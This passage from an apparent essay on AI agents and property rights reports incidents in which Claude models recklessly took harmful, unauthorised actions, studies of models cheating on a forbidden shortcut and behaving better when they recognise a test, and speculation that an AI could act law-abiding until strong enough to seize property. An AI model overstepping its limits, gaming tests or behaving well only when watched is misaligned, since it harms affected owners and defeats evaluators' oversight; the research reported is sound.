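Anthropic concluded that the models recklessly pursued their assigned exercises and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic was judging its own models, though it had agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR.

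In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 4.7, which was involved in another of the incidents, became less likely to continue the attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

These incidents are the clearest evidence that an AI can violate property rights without wanting anything for itself. They also suggest that some of the deterrents in the earlier models might fail. A self-interested AI would at least consider whether it might lose something by intruding, but an AI focused on a task might not consider this.

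### Good behaviour during a test

A model's behaviour is harder to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trick, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

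peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect on cheating in a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it 34 per cent of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

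A drop of that size could affect selection. In the earlier example, people had to withdraw a little over 9 per cent of the rule-bending AIs in each round to stop them from spreading. If testers gave each AI one test per round and withdrew those they caught, rule-benders that cheated in 34 per cent of tests would disappear, but those that cheated in 7 per cent would spread. Two tests per round would catch enough of the second group to stop them from spreading. No number of tests would catch an AI that always recognised tests and always behaved well in them.

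It is unclear how often this happens outside such experiments. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changed what the model did.

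### Agents with nothing of their own

Even an AI that didn't know it was being tested would have little to gain or lose in these experiments. The vending machine's balance is only a score, and an AI that cheats a supplier on the last day won't need that supplier again. Borah's king can't keep its winnings for another game. The experiments therefore mostly lack the main reasons for restraint in the earlier arguments, such as years of future trade or the fear of being robbed by a stronger AI.

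An AI with lasting goals and its own property might be more honest than these agents, because it would have a reputation and savings to protect. It would also have more reason to behave well until it was strong enough to take what it wanted. Researchers can watch a patient king reach the last round of a twelve-round game, but an AI waiting for a chance to seize land might look exactly like a law-abiding one for years.

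Researchers could test this question more directly by letting agents keep their money and memories over hundreds of games, with stronger agents joining over time. They could then see whether the older agents defended the property of those who could no longer earn anything or helped the newcomers take it.
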